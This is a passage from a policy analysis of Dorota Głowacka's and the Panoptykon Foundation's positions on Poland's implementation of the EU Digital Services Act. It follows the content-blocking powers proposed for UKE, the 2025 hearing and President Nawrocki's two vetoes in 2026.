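It is harder to tell whether she was right to expect more progress against illegal disinformation. In September 2025, after about twenty Russian drones had entered Polish airspace, the Res Futura collective analysed around 200,000 online mentions from one night that spread the Russian version of events, some of them blaming Ukraine. Szymielewicz treats this as a failure by the platforms, and the number suggests that false claims still spread very fast. But it does not measure how many of the posts were illegal, or how much the algorithms contributed.

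### A thin record on AI law

Głowacka has dealt with AI mainly through recommender systems. Her clearest contribution on AI law is *Digital technologies as a means of repression and social control* (2021), a study for the European Parliament's human-rights subcommittee that she wrote with Richard Youngs of the think tank Carnegie Europe and two supporting researchers. The study examines how governments outside the EU use technology against their own populations and what the EU could do about it.

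The study starts from the principle that human-rights treaties already apply to digital technology. A government that uses it to restrict people's rights must have a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and the restriction must be necessary and proportionate. But there was no comprehensive international agreement designed for AI. The usual legal concepts of "harm" and "victim" were also a poor fit for AI, since automated systems can affect large groups that are hard to define.

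Głowacka and her co-authors recommended that the EU push for a binding agreement on AI with human-rights safeguards at every stage, from design to use. They wanted the EU to coordinate its AI rules with a treaty the Council of Europe was considering, because the treaty could also apply to countries outside the EU. They also asked the EU to take up "privatised censorship" abroad, after Facebook and Twitter had blocked activists from the Middle East and North Africa.

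The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. On 3 July 2026, Poland passed a law to organise the supervision of AI systems under that act, *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (Dziennik Ustaw, 2026). No known article or public statement by Głowacka deals with either law, and the Panoptykon Foundation's description of her field does not mention AI. Szymielewicz has argued under her own name that the planned Digital Fairness Act, an EU consumer-protection law, should support stricter enforcement of the DSA.

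## The dispute over Poland's law implementing the Digital Services Act

The DSA applies directly in every EU state, but by 17 February 2024 each state had to appoint a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises the regulation, and lay down penalties and procedures for users' complaints. Poland missed the deadline. The dispute that followed lasted almost three years and was mostly about giving officials the power to order the removal of online content, which the DSA did not require. Głowacka opposed this power in its early form because it gave authors too little protection. She later defended the act that parliament passed, which President Karol Nawrocki vetoed.

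### A power the DSA did not require

A new government took office in December 2023, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs presented its plan for the DSA a month later. Two rounds of consultation followed. According to Panoptykon in EDRi's *President's veto further delays the implementation of the DSA in Poland* (2026), the controversy began when the government used the same bill to add national rules on blocking illegal content. Under these rules, the head of the Office of Electronic Communications (UKE), Poland's telecommunications regulator, would decide quickly whether a platform had to block a post. Panoptykon understood the motive, because two years after the DSA came into force, platforms were still full of scams, images of child sexual abuse and abusive images made with AI.

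Accounts differ on which ministry proposed this and when. Głowacka told Seavon (2026), for *Poland's DSA Veto Shows How National Politics Can Stall EU Tech Rules*, that an early draft came from the Ministry of Justice in 2025. The documents point to the Ministry of Digital Affairs and to 2024, though the slip does not affect her argument. Panoptykon and HFHR's (HFPC in Polish) joint position, *Stanowisko ws. projektu ustawy implementującej Akt o usługach cyfrowych* (2025), concerns the blocking article in a draft of 13 December 2024. The Ombudsman wrote to the Minister of Digital Affairs about the proposal in February 2025, and the same ministry answered the public's comments.

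### The 2025 hearing

The bill had a public hearing in 2025. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji) summarised the speeches in a table and replied to them, so the table gives Głowacka's submission in the ministry's words.

Speaking for Panoptykon, Głowacka urged the authorities not to delay the DSA any further. But she warned that the Polish law could silence critics, because it gave the power to block content to an institution with no experience of such cases. She also supported a public, independent check on moderation by the largest platforms, whose decisions she considered arbitrary. She had taken much the same view at the Ombudsman's debate in 2016.

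Panoptykon made the first four demands below together with HFHR. The last column shows what the act contained when parliament passed it in November 2025.

| Głowacka's demand | The ministry's reply | The act of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit blocking to serious crimes, such as incitement to hatred | It was considering a list of specific offences and might drop the most disputed areas | 27 listed offences |
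| Hear the author of the content | It was considering a notice sent through the platform; authors who answered could take part | Authors could take part in the proceedings |
| Allow an appeal to the ordinary courts | It was consulting the Ministry of Justice about a simpler type of court procedure | Courts could review orders, and an appeal suspended the order |
| Secure expertise and pluralism at UKE | No specific reply | Officials involved in orders had to be politically independent; a public register would list the decisions |
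| Make the restoration procedure usable for most people | No specific reply | Wider grounds for restoring content |

The ministry also promised that orders would no longer take effect immediately by default, but only in the most blatant cases, which it had yet to define. It defended the orders by saying they would give Polish users the same protection as people in other EU states.

HFHR's speaker, Cezary Węgliński, wanted a procedure against illegal content because hate speech was hurting vulnerable people. But he feared that mayors and company owners would use loosely worded rules to remove critical articles, and he objected to including infringements of personal rights. A reputation firm like the one in Głowacka's study of press archives might have preferred a quick application to UKE over a lawsuit. The ministry replied that personal rights fell outside the bill.

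Anna Garwolińska of IAB Polska, an internet industry employers' association, also objected. She doubted that the head of UKE was competent to assess crimes or copyright disputes, and wanted courts to issue the orders. She also pointed out that only hosting services could remove a single item, while other providers might have to block far more. The ministry answered that where a provider could not block the item itself, UKE might put the website's whole domain on a warning list, a possibility that became a central issue in 2026.

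Garwolińska also asked the government to put the blocking rules in a separate bill so that the rest of the DSA could go ahead. The government did this only after the President vetoed the combined act.

Other speakers worried more about slow removals. Julia Kata of Trans-Fuzja, a foundation for transgender people, said that platforms took too long to remove transphobic posts or left them up, which was unacceptable when the posts threatened particular people. Transgender people also had little legal protection in Poland and found it hard to bring civil cases. Jakub Szymik of the Digital Democracy Observatory Foundation accepted that UKE might improve on a system in which platforms often decided automatically.

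### What parliament passed

The government's September 2025 draft, *Ustawa o zmianie ustawy o świadczeniu usług drogą elektroniczną* (2025), was a bill to amend the 2002 law on electronic services. Parliament passed the final act on 21 November.

If a councillor wanted UKE to block an activist's post about corruption in the town hall, UKE would first have to find that the post involved one of the 27 offences. A complaint that the post was unfair or embarrassing would therefore fail. If the councillor alleged a listed offence, the activist could respond before UKE decided. If UKE still ordered the platform to block the post, the activist could appeal, and the post would stay online until a judge ruled.

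The act also let UKE order platforms to restore content in certain situations. Panoptykon had campaigned for this as a quicker remedy than a lawsuit like SIN's. Panoptykon found the government's first version too narrow because it left out accounts that a platform had removed by mistake and cases where the platform's terms conflicted with the author's freedom of expression. Members of parliament widened the provision at Panoptykon's request.

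The act therefore included most of what Głowacka had asked for at the hearing. It was weakest on pluralism at UKE. Politically independent officials help protect against pressure from ministers, but they do not bring a range of views or expertise in free speech. In January 2026 Panoptykon was still asking for an advisory council with members from civil society and for more money and staff for the coordinator.

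### The first veto

On 5 January 2026, while the act awaited President Nawrocki's signature, Panoptykon published an appeal by psychologists, social scientists and technology specialists. According to Polskie Radio (2026), they warned that blocking the DSA would leave children exposed to unsafe content and addictive algorithms. Nawrocki vetoed the act four days later.

He called the DSA a generally good regulation and said the government had spoiled it by adding censorship. He argued that free speech would depend on the arbitrary decisions of an official supervised by the Prime Minister, and compared this to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *1984*. He also opposed public money for trusted flaggers, whom he described as censors of "wrongthinking", although they only report illegal content.

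Głowacka told Seavon that concerns about the early draft had been "entirely justified", because it let UKE block content without a proper procedure. But she said the safeguards added later had greatly reduced the risk to free speech. She concluded that the veto "lacked substantive justification and was purely political in nature".

Głowacka had the better argument about the text of the act. It would have let an author who disagreed with an official's decision challenge it before a judge and keep the post online in the meantime. Nawrocki's objection that officials would decide what people could say fitted the draft of December 2024 much better than the act he vetoed.

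Some risk remained because the court could protect only people who appealed. Some authors would probably not have challenged a doubtful order, much as some newsrooms in Głowacka's HFHR survey had given in to demands. Offences such as incitement to hatred also depend heavily on context, so even a short list of crimes would have left UKE with difficult decisions.

Her claim about the President's motive is harder to support. Politics may well have influenced Nawrocki, who is aligned with the right-wing opposition and has often used his office against the government. But in September 2026 he signed a separate law on the coordinator that did not contain the blocking power, which suggests that he objected at least partly to the power itself.

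The veto also harmed the free speech that Nawrocki wanted to protect, because it blocked the procedure for restoring posts and accounts that platforms had wrongly removed. Głowacka said users could not wait any longer for a law that offered "a real chance" to hold technology companies accountable.

### Whether Poland had a coordinator

Poland had a coordinator for limited purposes when Seavon reported in January 2026 that it was the only EU state without one. The government had named the head of UKE to the role by resolution on 13 May 2025, as Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji explained in its replies to the hearing. The appointment covered only technical and organisational tasks. It let the head of UKE participate fully in the European Board for Digital Services, where the national coordinators work together, but it did not authorise decisions about citizens or companies.

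For users, the result was much the same as having no coordinator. The resolution did not satisfy the European Commission either. In 2025 the Commission had taken Poland and four other states to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to apply the DSA correctly, and the case against Poland was still going ahead in January 2026.

### Two bills instead of one

After the veto, the government split the law into two bills. One covered what the DSA required, including the coordinator, and the other covered the procedures for blocking and restoring content.

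The second bill kept several of the safeguards. In early 2026 the Ombudsman's office welcomed the closed list of offences and a provision for taking more evidence in complicated cases (RPO, 2026). The text published by the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, let users seek restoration if a platform had interfered with their freedom of expression or had made an obvious mistake. These were the two kinds of case Panoptykon had complained about in 2025. The chair of the National Broadcasting Council (KRRiT) would handle content on video-sharing platforms, and UKE would handle the rest.

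KRRiT wanted a clearer division of responsibilities between the authorities. It also warned, in *A Coherent System for Overseeing Online Content* (2026), that the new laws must not become a form of censorship or a tool for restricting public debate.

The Polish Information Processing Society (PTI), a computing association, raised a more technical objection. The bill provided for a register of domains that internet providers would have to block within 48 hours. In its February opinion, the society warned that this could also cut people off from lawful content (PTI, 2026). It suggested dropping the register or keeping it for exceptional cases under a court order. It also said the authorities should first try to block the specific page, and should periodically review any blocked domain.

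In June Panoptykon asked for the law to be stronger in one respect, by letting officials make a removal order take effect immediately. UODO's *Ochrona dzieci i walka z deepfakeami wymagają bardziej rygorystycznych przepisów* reports that both the foundation and the head of UODO, the data-protection authority, wanted this power. UODO was concerned about children and deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings. If an appeal automatically suspends a removal order, a fake sexual image can spread widely in the meantime and seriously harm the person shown.

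This was a change of emphasis for Panoptykon. In January Głowacka had cited automatic suspension as one of the safeguards that made the first act acceptable. The two positions are compatible if immediate orders are rare and a court can quickly reverse them, but a broad exception would bring back much of the risk she had warned about in 2025.

### The second veto

Nawrocki signed the coordinator law in September, and it came into force on 6 November 2026. Poland can now penalise platforms that break the DSA, according to Interia Biznes' *Prezydent podpisał ustawę pozwalającą na wdrożenie DSA* (2026). The bill that the Sejm published divided supervision among three authorities. UOKiK would enforce the rules for online marketplaces and handle other breaches that harm consumers, KRRiT would supervise video-sharing platforms, and UKE would take the remaining cases.

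Parliament passed the blocking bill in October. Notes From Poland's *Polish president vetoes law on removing harmful online content, warning of "censorship"* (2026) describes two of its main powers. The heads of UKE and KRRiT could order platforms to block content involving violence or threats based on race, nationality, ethnicity, religion or political affiliation. At the request of the police or a prosecutor, they could also immediately block content that encouraged suicide or self-harm, or in which someone accepted a contract to commit murder. These powers met part of what Panoptykon and UODO had asked for in June.

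The right-wing and far-right opposition voted against the bill or abstained. Ordo Iuris, a conservative legal institute, asked the President to veto it, as PCh24.pl's *„Nie” dla unijnej ustawy cenzorskiej! Instytut Ordo Iuris apeluje do prezydenta Nawrockiego* (2026) reported. The President vetoed the bill on 13 November.

In a statement quoted in wPolityce.pl's *Kluczowa decyzja prezydenta! Zawetował tę ustawę* (2026), Nawrocki again warned of an "official-censor" who would decide what was allowed on the internet. According to InternetUA's *Президент Польщі ветував законопроєкт про цифрові послуги* (2026), he was satisfied that the government had separated the EU rules from the blocking rules, but said it had widened officials' powers at the last stage.

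The president's most specific objection concerned the domain register. He said that one illegal comment would get an entire news or educational site blocked, in breach of the constitutional rule that restrictions on rights must be proportionate. He added that the threat of blocking alone would let officials put pressure on a site's moderation. Petryszyn (2026), in *Prezydenckie weto i obawy o cenzurę. Nowe zasady blokowania treści wstrzymane*, quotes these reasons and the reply of the digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, who said that citizens would lose most from the veto, while large platforms and people who used the internet to break the law would gain.

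This objection is stronger than the one Nawrocki made in January. The computing society had raised the same problem nine months earlier, and blocking a whole domain can affect thousands of people who have done nothing wrong. But he presented the worst case as certain. The ministry had first suggested listing domains for cases where a provider could not block the illegal item itself, and a normal news site can delete a comment. Parliament could have answered much of the criticism by requiring a court order before anyone blocked a domain.

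Głowacka's last known public comments on the law date from January. Her defence of the first act does not automatically extend to the second, the October version, because that one allowed immediate blocking in some cases. In December, Małgorzata Kozak and Sylwia Giza took a position close to her earlier one, arguing in *Ekspertki o decyzji prezydenta* (2026) that the vetoed rules were imperfect but would have provided the beginnings of a system against the most blatant abuses.

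Gazeta.pl's *Polska jedynym krajem w UE, w którym koordynator DSA nie ma uprawnień* describes Poland as the only EU country whose coordinator cannot block illegal content. Its headline says the coordinator has no powers, which is wrong, since the law signed in September allows penalties. In August, the Polish government asked the European Commission to fine Meta €250 million for allegedly failing to deal properly with fraudulent advertisements.

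The second veto also blocked the restoration procedure. A Polish user who loses an account can still complain under the DSA or sue, but cannot ask UKE to order the account restored.
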